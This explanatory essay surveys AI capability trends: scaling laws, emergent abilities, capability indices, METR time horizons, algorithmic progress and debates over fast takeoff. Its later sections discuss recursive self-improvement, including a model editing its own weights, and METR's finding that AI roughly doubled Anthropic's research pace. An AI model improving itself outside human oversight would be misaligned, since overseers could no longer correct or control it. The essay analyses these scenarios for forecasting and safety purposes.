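The usual measure of a language model's prediction error is its loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment of text that really came next. Kaplan's curve from 2020 related loss to training compute alone. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a version that separates the size of the model from the amount of text:

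L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of text fragments it trains on. E is the error that no model can remove, because human writing is not fully predictable. Hoffmann's group estimated E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Other researchers later fitted somewhat different constants to the same data but kept the form of the equation.

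The formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99, for DeepMind's model Gopher, which had 280 billion adjustable numbers and trained on 300 billion fragments of text. Most of the removable error, the 0.251, came from too little text. So DeepMind used a similar amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion fragments. Its predicted loss was 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test, including an exam in 57 subjects on which it scored 67.6 per cent to Gopher's 60.

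A fall in average loss from 1.99 to 1.94 means that the model is on average as unsure as someone choosing among 6.9 equally likely fragments instead of 7.3. Because the average covers everything people write about, a large change in one skill can have almost no effect on it. Suppose one fragment in 10,000 is the answer to a multiplication problem, and a new model raises the probability it gives the right answer from 0.7 per cent to 100 per cent. The loss on those fragments falls from 5 to 0, but the average falls by only 5 ÷ 10,000, or 0.0005, which is too small to notice on a scaling curve.

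The loss curve also covers only initial training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be at the end of that stage, but loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. Models with similar loss can therefore differ in ability. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss on OpenAI's own test text, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general index of ability. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below o1 and o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper one.

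### Did abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, published in 2022 by Jason Wei and colleagues, collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did well. In simple arithmetic, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until the one with 13 billion parameters, where the score rose sharply. The paper argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. It also warned that accepting only exact answers might hide gradual improvement.

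Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo turned that warning into the main explanation a year later, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). In a large public collection of tasks, they found that more than 92 per cent of the reported emergent abilities had appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, the sudden rise became gradual. By choosing a harsh enough rule, they also made image-processing networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly, which nobody had reported for such networks before.

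The arithmetic behind their argument is the same as for early chips and for step-by-step reasoning, here with 30 steps that all have to be right:

| Accuracy per step | Chance of finishing 30 steps | Steps it can finish half the time |
|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 4% | 7 |
| **95%** | 21% | 14 |
| **98%** | 55% | 34 |
| **99%** | 74% | 69 |
| **99.9%** | 97% | 693 |

Cutting the error rate per step from 10 per cent to 1 per cent raises the success rate on the 30-step task from 4 per cent to 74 per cent. A steady fall in errors per step therefore looks like the sudden appearance of an ability to someone who records only finished tasks.

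Wei answered that for many tasks the harsh rule is the right one. If a user asks for 15 + 23, the answer should be 38, and giving partial credit for 37 doesn't help show whether the model can add. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues raised a different objection in 2024. They plotted test scores against loss instead of model size and found that on some tasks, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value. This happened even with smooth scoring rules, so harsh scoring can't be the whole explanation.

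Schaeffer and others then studied why multiple-choice scores remain so hard to forecast. A model's score depends on both the probability it gives the right option and how it divides the rest among the wrong ones, and the average loss doesn't determine that division. Charlie Snell and colleagues had more success by giving small models extra training on the task, which made the ability appear earlier. They could sometimes use the results to predict when models without that training would acquire the ability, at up to about four times the small models' compute.

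Schaeffer's group was probably right about most of the early examples, but this helps forecasters less than it may seem to, because they have to know which smooth quantity to track before the ability appears, and people often work that out afterwards. A gradual cause can also have a sudden effect. An exploit that gets 29 of 30 steps right does not take over a computer. An employer who has to check every answer saves little time until errors are rare, and can then stop checking abruptly. The first flight across the Atlantic also depended on passing a threshold.

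### One index, two straight lines

AlexNet is the usual example of a leap in AI. AI Impacts found that it was less than ten years ahead of the earlier trend, whether progress is measured by the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse. The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 25.8 per cent in 2011, a drop of 2.4 points. In 2012 AlexNet cut it by a further 10.5 points, to 15.3 per cent. That would have taken 4.4 years at the earlier rate, so AlexNet was 3.4 years early. It was about five years early by the logarithm and about seven by the inverse.

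That trend is weak because it rests on two contests. The plain error rate also left little room for a larger jump, since even a program that made no mistakes would have been just under ten years ahead of the trend. The record for chess programs is longer, and AI Impacts found no jump of ten years in their ratings between 1984 and 2018.

For language models, the broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It combines dozens of benchmarks, so that it can go on rising after any one of them has reached its ceiling. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, of the general form

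expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b the difficulty of the benchmark and a how sharply scores respond to ability. On the index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 stands at 130 and GPT-5 from August 2025 at 150. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's model of September 2026 a score of 166. GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 have since taken the top places.

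The scores of record-setting models lie close to two straight lines. Models without special training in reasoning gained about 6 points a year, and reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. All 13 reasoning models that set a record up to June 2026 did so within two months of the date the reasoning line predicts. Epoch AI fitted the line to those same models, which makes the match look closer than it would on new models, but GPT-6 Astra came later and scored within about a point of the line's projection.

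The second line starts 4.7 points above the first, which is about nine months of progress at the old pace. The arrival of reasoning models was therefore a very small jump when measured in years of progress. The steeper slope had a larger effect. By December 2026 the new line had reached 169, while the old one would have reached 147, a gap of 22 points that is equal to nearly three and a half years of progress at the old pace.

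Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each of four data series and checking how well they predicted the rest. For three of the series (the index, a set of mathematics tests and a measure of task length), two separate lines did best, with the second two to three times as steep as the first. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data aren't enough to tell whether progress changed pace once or has been speeding up all along.

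Even the date of the break is uncertain. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out.

The fourth series, a set of unusual machine-learning puzzles called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. A model gets only five attempts at each puzzle and no outside tools, and developers have not trained models for such conditions. The three series that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. There is much less evidence of acceleration outside those subjects.

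Another weakness of the index is that its slope depends on how the scale is built. Benchmarks can establish fairly well that one model is better than another, but a ten-point gap between 150 and 160 need not represent the same difference in ability as one between 120 and 130. A measure in hours avoids some of that problem.

### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon as a measure of AI capability in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and security tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which this curve falls to 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people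 two hours, which the model usually finishes several times faster.

In the first results, which went back to 2019, the horizon doubled about every seven months, with signs of a faster pace from 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update put the horizon of the best models at about a full working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. Yearly growth therefore rose from a little over threefold to tenfold. The index also shows growth speeding up, at roughly the same time.

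The third column of the table above suggests why the growth should be exponential. If errors per step fall by a constant percentage each month, the number of steps that a model can finish half the time rises by a constant percentage too. Real tasks fit this pattern less neatly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Some tasks evidently need a skill that the model lacks, however few steps they have.

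The horizon has become difficult to measure as models have improved. By May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks of that length. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster's post from early 2026, reports that METR had 19 software tasks of more than eight hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. That result, from February, already made the forecaster's expectations for the end of the year look too low. METR has since added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

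The results don't seem to depend much on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its collection of tasks in January 2026 and retested 14 models, most of the new estimates fell within the margins of error of the old ones (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

Critics doubt that the measure describes ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares it with data OpenAI and Google published on how AI performs on real tasks inside the companies. For an 80 per cent chance of success, Naam's extrapolation from the charts gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, while the company data suggest about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the charts predict.

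The difference in level is not very surprising. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than real work, that models do much worse when people judge the whole result, and that horizons probably vary by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. Naam's figure of 26.7 hours was also converted from index scores, not measured directly. The slower growth is more serious, because the trend on clean tasks would be a poor guide if messy work followed a different trend. But the record covers only four months at one company, and some of the tasks employees hand to a model may be impossible.

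Other evidence supports Naam about judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The steep trends hold for work that a program can check, but nobody yet has a comparable series for work that a person must judge.

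### A very fast trend and a ruler marked in decades

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. When the tier opened in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent (rounded to 98 in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*) on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

Steady progress can produce this apparent leap if the test score follows an S-shaped curve as ability rises. The best model on the index scored about 147.5 in the summer of 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166. A curve drawn through just those two points and the two test scores has a = 0.36 and b = 155.7. It gives an expected score of 11 per cent at an ability of 150, 44 per cent at 155, 82 per cent at 160 and 97 per cent at 165. On the reasoning trend, ability rises from 150 to 160 in about eight and a half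 months, which raises the expected score by 71 percentage points. Epoch AI also notes that on steep curves in general, a small gain in ability produces a large gain in score.

The years-of-progress measure isn't very informative for such a test. Tier 4 scores rose by about 79 points a year, so ten years of progress would be 790 points on a scale that ends at 100. Task length has no ceiling, but the ten-year threshold is just as unreachable. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, a model released a year after the last one and ten years ahead of the trend would have to go from tasks of one week to tasks of about two billion years.

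| Event | Earlier pace | Gain | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AlexNet, 2012** | 2.4 points of error a year | 10.5 points in a year | 3.4 |
| **First reasoning models, 2024** | 6.4 index points a year | 4.7 points above the old line | 0.7 |
| **Mythos Preview, April 2026** | Epoch AI's trend for exploiting flaws | | About 0.6 |
| **OpenAI's loss, February to November 2026** | 0.022 a year | About 0.12 in nine months | About 4.6 |

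The last row shows a change in slope. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models has been falling about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. The table is based on the assumption that this pace lasted until November. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, so the gain may be smaller in other subjects. Epoch AI's index did not accelerate in the same way in 2026, another sign that loss and ability can change at different rates.

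Mythos Preview caused the most alarm of any case in the table, although its lead over the trend was the smallest. Epoch AI concluded in June 2026 that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. A 26-year jump in superconductors in 1986 required almost nobody outside physics to act that year. Seven months mattered more in hacking because AI's ability there was growing so fast. If it grows about tenfold a year, as task length does, seven months of progress is a 3.8-fold increase. A hospital that expected to have a year to replace old software would have had five months, and replacing it would have taken just as long as before.

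Comparing a jump with the usual scatter around its trend may be more useful. Mythos Preview's seven-month jump was unusual by that standard, since it was more than three times the largest departure of any record-setting reasoning model from Epoch AI's trend line. However, the jump was on a measure of one skill, which naturally scatters more than an average of dozens like Epoch AI's.

It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also ahead in general ability. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* relied on outside estimates in the spring because Epoch AI had not published a score. Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class that Anthropic released in June, scored 162.5, almost exactly on the trend line. If Mythos Preview was already that good in April, it was two and a half months ahead of the trend in general ability, and most of its lead was specific to hacking.

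Public scores can also lag behind the capabilities of laboratories' internal models. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2. A trend based on public releases would not show a jump inside a company until the company released the model.

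### More computing or better methods?

Compute and methods multiply. A model that uses four times as many operations, each of which achieves twice as much as before, is equivalent to one with eight times the compute and the old methods. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute behind leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary more:

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain in efficiency per year |
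|---|---|---|
| ***Algorithmic progress in language models*** | Prediction error, 2012 to 2023 | About 2.8 times |
| **Ho and colleagues** | Scores on many benchmarks | About 6 times |
| **Patel and Han** | Easy tests on very small models, 2019 to 2025 | About 1.9 times |

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) extended Hoffmann's formula with terms that let the effective size of a model and its data grow over time. It found that the compute needed to reach a given prediction error halved about every eight months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and colleagues, used benchmark scores instead and estimated faster progress. Part of the difference is probably due to improvements in post-training, which benchmarks pick up and prediction error misses.

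Whether compute or better methods contribute more to progress depends on which of these estimates is used. Suppose compute grows 4.5-fold a year. Methods then account for 41 per cent of the yearly doublings in effective compute if they improve 2.8-fold a year, and 54 per cent if they improve sixfold.

Anthropic's disclosures of December 2026 suggest that recent gains in capability came more from better methods than from more compute. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated these gains, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders estimate that GPT-4's training, which finished in 2022, took around 2 × 10²⁵. If that is right, most of these Claude models used less than five times as much compute as GPT-4. At 4.5-fold growth a year, compute would have risen more than 90-fold in three years. The disclosures are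 the best evidence available on the question, because outsiders had been guessing the compute and their guesses were too high. However, they cover only Anthropic, not OpenAI or Google.

It would be a mistake to conclude that computing power has stopped mattering. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

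progress in methods ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45.

With the same researchers, doubling the compute for experiments then speeds up progress by 37 per cent. The exponents are rough guesses, and Tadepalli is responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which deals with AI's own contribution to the work. But it is hard to dispute that some of the progress counted as better methods in the statistics came from buying more chips.

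### A few large ideas or many small ones?

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared the effects of better text and better model recipes on training efficiency. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a published collection of text, then trained small models using various combinations of the two. Over the period, better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains hardly depended on each other, and adding their separate effects accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in scores.

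Better training text came from many modest changes, such as collecting more of the web, removing duplicates and training a program to pick out useful pages. Training methods have improved in a similar way in a public contest, where entrants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight processors. By early 2025 some 20 records had cut the time from 45 minutes to about three, an average gain of 15 per cent each. According to METR (2026), developers have used some of these improvements at full scale. The Chinese models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 were trained with Muon, a method from the contest for adjusting a network's numbers.

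Small experiments may be misleading, though. Patel and Han's gains combine to a factor of 44 in six years, whereas a sixfold gain every year would be a factor of more than 46,000. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, examines a similar gap. Earlier work implied that methods had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team switched off the main innovations one by one in small models and added estimates for the rest from other papers, but could explain a factor of less than 100.

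Most of the missing gain depended on scale. The transformer's advantage over the older networks that read one word at a time grows as training compute grows. Allowing for this, Gundlach's group could explain a gain of about 6,900-fold, most of it from the move to the transformer. For large models, then, one idea from 2017 improved efficiency more than a great many later refinements, and its benefit kept growing for years as compute increased. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a technique improves efficiency by a tenth in a small training run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times as large.

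This helps explain how a deliberate breakthrough can leave so little trace on a curve. The transformer's gain came gradually after 2017, growing each time somebody built a larger model, so it looks like accumulation in the record. This dependence on scale also makes the effects of compute and methods hard to separate, since neither would have achieved much without the other. Patel and Han make a related point about their own result, noting that much research on model design was meant to keep very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that tests on small models can't detect.

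Reinforcement learning for reasoning is the main large idea since then. o3 scored 22 index points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss, so the gain must have come almost entirely from what OpenAI did after initial training. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a forum post from around the time of GPT-5's release, suggested that the faster trend was a one-time effect of developers quickly raising their compute for reinforcement learning from very little to the level of initial training. Once it reached that level, growth would return to its old pace, and the speedup would have moved the trend forward by less than a year.

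That has not happened so far. The task-length trend was still running at the faster pace in November 2026, and the index is already more than three years ahead of its old trend line. But the reasoning behind the prediction still applies. Chip progress looked smooth because many independent improvements averaged out, but it still slowed in 1975 when one large contribution ran out. If reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has supplied most of the extra speed since 2024, the AI trend depends on one contribution to a similar degree, and a straight line through two years of data would not show when that contribution is nearly used up.

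## Could AI research produce a sudden jump?

If reinforcement learning stopped delivering gains, AI progress would slow down. Progress could also speed up far beyond the present trend. People who expect this usually think it would happen because someone finds a new design that makes today's methods obsolete, or because AI does so much of the research that it speeds up its own improvement.

### A brain in a basement

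In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work full-time on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that a single project, possibly a small one, could take an AI from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within weeks or less. Much of his evidence came from evolution. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains and have much the same layout, and the two lines separated only a few million years ago, yet only humans have travelled to the Moon. A modest change in brain design had apparently produced an enormous gain in ability.

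This scenario went out of fashion when language models began to improve in a different way, through billions of dollars and the work of thousands of people. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, revived it in *Foom and Doom* (2025). ("Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for such a rapid rise.) Byrnes expects the danger to come from a kind of AI that nobody has built yet, rather than from language models, which he does not expect to become superintelligent.

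1. A much better way of learning exists, because the human brain uses one. People invented language, farming and physics without a teacher who already knew them, whereas language models learn mostly from what people have written.
2. The core of that method is simple enough for researchers to discover. Much of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, seems to apply similar learning rules to very different problems.
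3. It would not need much computing power. A brain runs on about 20 watts and learns from one person's experience.
4. Early versions would look unimpressive. A weak language model is already useful because it copies people, but a system that has to work everything out for itself has little to show until it learns about as well as people do.
5. Nothing special happens at the human level, so the same method would soon go beyond it.

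Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. A team of 15 could do 30 person-years of work in two years without any help from AI.

The first step is hard to dispute. The second and third are much less certain, since nobody knows how much of the brain's ability comes from a general learning method and how much from specialised parts refined over a very long period of evolution. The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, because if early versions were useful, companies would sell them, competitors would copy them, and the new design would show up as a trend long before it became dangerous.

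### Does a worse version come first?

Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, argued in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably have built a slightly less capable one, which will already have changed the world a good deal. He expected this because many people would be trying to build such an AI, and even a mediocre version would be worth a lot of money.

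Christiano also proposed a test, which counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, while the world economy now grows by about 3 per cent and needs more than twenty years to double. Even a "slow" takeoff would therefore be faster than any growth in history. AI would also have large effects earlier in a slow takeoff, because the slightly worse systems would already have transformed the economy when the best ones arrived. A four-year doubling could hardly be complete before about 2030, so if output doubled in a single year before then, Christiano would have been wrong.

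His answer to the argument from chimpanzees is that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, at which chimpanzees did well, and not for the ability to do science. AI developers do select for useful work, so they would probably find a way to make a system with a chimpanzee-sized brain useful before building a larger one. AI Impacts makes the same reply and adds that humans may owe much of their success to language and shared inventions rather than to individual intelligence.

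The easy copying of software doesn't change this much. Copying can amplify a jump that has already happened, but it's hard to see how it could cause one. Somebody who has trained a powerful AI can run a great many copies, which seems to imply a sudden leap in the world's supply of intelligence. AI Impacts answers with the example of a new audio player. Millions of people can install it on the day it comes out, but on each machine it replaces a player that was only slightly worse.

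The case histories mostly support Christiano. The transformer was a new design that made older language programs obsolete, but its advantage grew over years as people built larger models. Nuclear weapons fit Byrnes better. With half the necessary uranium, the chain reaction dies out instead of producing half the explosion. The superconductors of the 1980s fall in between. A material that superconducted at 35 kelvin came first, but one that did so at 93 kelvin followed a year later. So even when a worse version comes first, the better one can follow very soon after.

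A chart that shows only the best AI systems can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. Suppose a new kind of AI improves tenfold a year but starts far behind language models. It sets no records while it is catching up, so it does not appear on the chart. When it overtakes language models, the chart bends sharply upwards, although the new design has improved steadily throughout. To see this coming, someone would have to follow the new design while it was still behind.

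Byrnes's conclusion depends on all five steps. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being right, given the ones before it, the chance that all five were right would be 17 per cent (0.7⁵). The 70 per cent is made up for illustration, and a reader who finds the steps more convincing will get a much higher result. AI Impacts found no strong reason to think that jumps are much more likely in AI than in other technologies, where they are rare, but it called the question open and was writing before large language models existed.

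### When does research feed on itself?

The second route needs no new design. In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows why an explosion might not follow. AI that improves AI creates a feedback loop, but each improvement uses up an easier idea and leaves harder ones. Progress speeds up by itself only if the gain in research ability outweighs the rise in difficulty.

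A simple version of the model fits in a few lines. Say that efficiency means how much AI capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, and that

speed of progress = research effort ÷ difficulty of the next idea.

Suppose that the next doubling of efficiency is always twice as hard as the last. The numbers of people and chips stay fixed, so any extra research effort has to come from better AI. If the first doubling takes 12 months, later ones take this long:

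| Research effort after each doubling | 2nd doubling | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5 times as great** | 16 months | 21 | 28 | 38 |
| **2 times as great** | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| **2.5 times as great** | 9.6 months | 7.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

In the first row, each generation of AI helps more than the last, but progress still slows down. In the last row, the intervals between doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into five years. Something such as a shortage of chips or a physical limit would stop that, though perhaps not before AI had improved a great deal.

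Cunningham and colleagues write the condition for such a self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three numbers:

return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of efficiency > 1.

They put the first number at about 1, because methods have become roughly three times as efficient each year while research effort has also tripled. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index and get 6.5, which means doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2). The second number then has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, so each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

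Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the real figure has been about 9 per cent, based on what engineers have reported about their own productivity since coding agents arrived. They call this a rough calculation and think the figure has been rising. At 9 per cent, the product is about 0.6, and doubling efficiency raises research effort only about 1.5-fold, as in the first row of the table. The assumed return to research of 1 may also be too high. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has grown much faster than threefold a year, the return is lower than 1, and the loop has to be stronger to sustain itself.

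The condition can also hold for a while and then fail. If half the cost of training a model comes from work that AI can make cheaper and half from work that it can't, then even reducing the first half to nothing cuts the total cost only by half. Other improvements have a limit. A program that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for this reason, in which AI quickly gets through the parts of research where results are easy to check, and progress then slows to the pace of the rest.

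Small loops of this kind already run. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese review of the field, describes an experiment that let a model edit its own 27 billion adjustable numbers. The model improved for eight rounds in a row and gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen. Smaller models gained nothing or became worse. In another study, checking whether the changes had helped accounted for 75 to 94 per cent of the cost, so checking may limit these loops more than the supply of ideas does.

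### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on how fast the loop now runs comes from one company. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, compute, staff numbers and AI use. On 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

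Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the figures:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| **Main estimate, from Anthropic's version of the capabilities index** | 1.9 times |
| **95 per cent confidence interval** | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| **Range across other ways of analysing the scores** | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| **With models from all developers included** | 1.4 times |
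| **Rates that would not have surprised METR** | 1.3 to 3 times |

Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't account for the choice of which models to include. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue for a single step up at Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace. If Anthropic happened to be slow before October 2025, a return to its normal pace would also look like acceleration.

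METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other things probably mattered more in late 2025. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. Brinsa reports that one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, while another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more of them.

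Employees in an informal poll estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who works 12 times as fast may still have to wait for a training run to finish, and some of the extra experiments will lead nowhere.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the reasons for the 80 per cent are also missing. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

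METR took no payment from Anthropic and kept control of its conclusions. It also disclosed that a team member had received and declined a job offer from the company. Those are reasons to take METR's judgement seriously, but the public evidence still consists mostly of that judgement.

Anthropic published a less alarming account in August than the one it gave METR. Publicly, it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models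 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

None of this is a discontinuity by the measure that AI Impacts applied to ships and telegraphs, because a year at 1.9 times the old pace puts progress only 0.9 years ahead of the trend. It is a change of slope, and its importance depends on whether the slope keeps getting steeper. If the pace doubled every year, AI would be 11 years ahead of its old trend after three years without a jump, because those years would bring 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 years of progress at the old rate.

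### From twice as fast to no human researchers?

Cotra argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain for the researchers. If more compute and better methods normally contribute 0.5 each to a total of 1, then reaching 2 with compute growing as before requires methods to contribute 1.5, three times as much as usual. But researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra uses a formula like Tadepalli's that weights labour and experiments equally (both exponents are 0.5), so tripling the progress from methods with the same chips takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gets a range of four to nine. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times. That is close to the employees' figure of 12, but the figure comes from a poll that METR considered very loose, so the match is weak evidence. If labour can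 replace experiments more easily than the formula assumes, a smaller gain would be enough.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the group's forecasts five days after METR's study came out. They consider AI a superhuman AI researcher roughly when a company would rather rely on its automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. In August the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put the chance of this before 2029 at 50 per cent. Now all of them expect it in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

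The forecast used several methods. Simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The group's model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only simulated futures in which AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. When they also required progress to be 1.2 times as fast in May, the dates became later.

Before METR's study, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up that large by then. Lifland and colleagues conclude that the model was wrong and look for the reason. But METR's figure is also uncertain, so such a strong conflict with the model is some reason to doubt the figure too. METR would also have found a pace of 1.3 times the old one unsurprising, and at that pace AI would account for a speed-up of only 1.24 times. The forecast moved by more than a year because of this one estimate, and it could move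 back just as easily.

### Reports from Google and OpenAI

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own work, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), and its internal capability index had kept rising steadily. Its newest model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment. AI wrote more than 75 per cent of Google's production code, but 虎嗅网 reports that only 11.9 per cent of code changes went through with very little human involvement.

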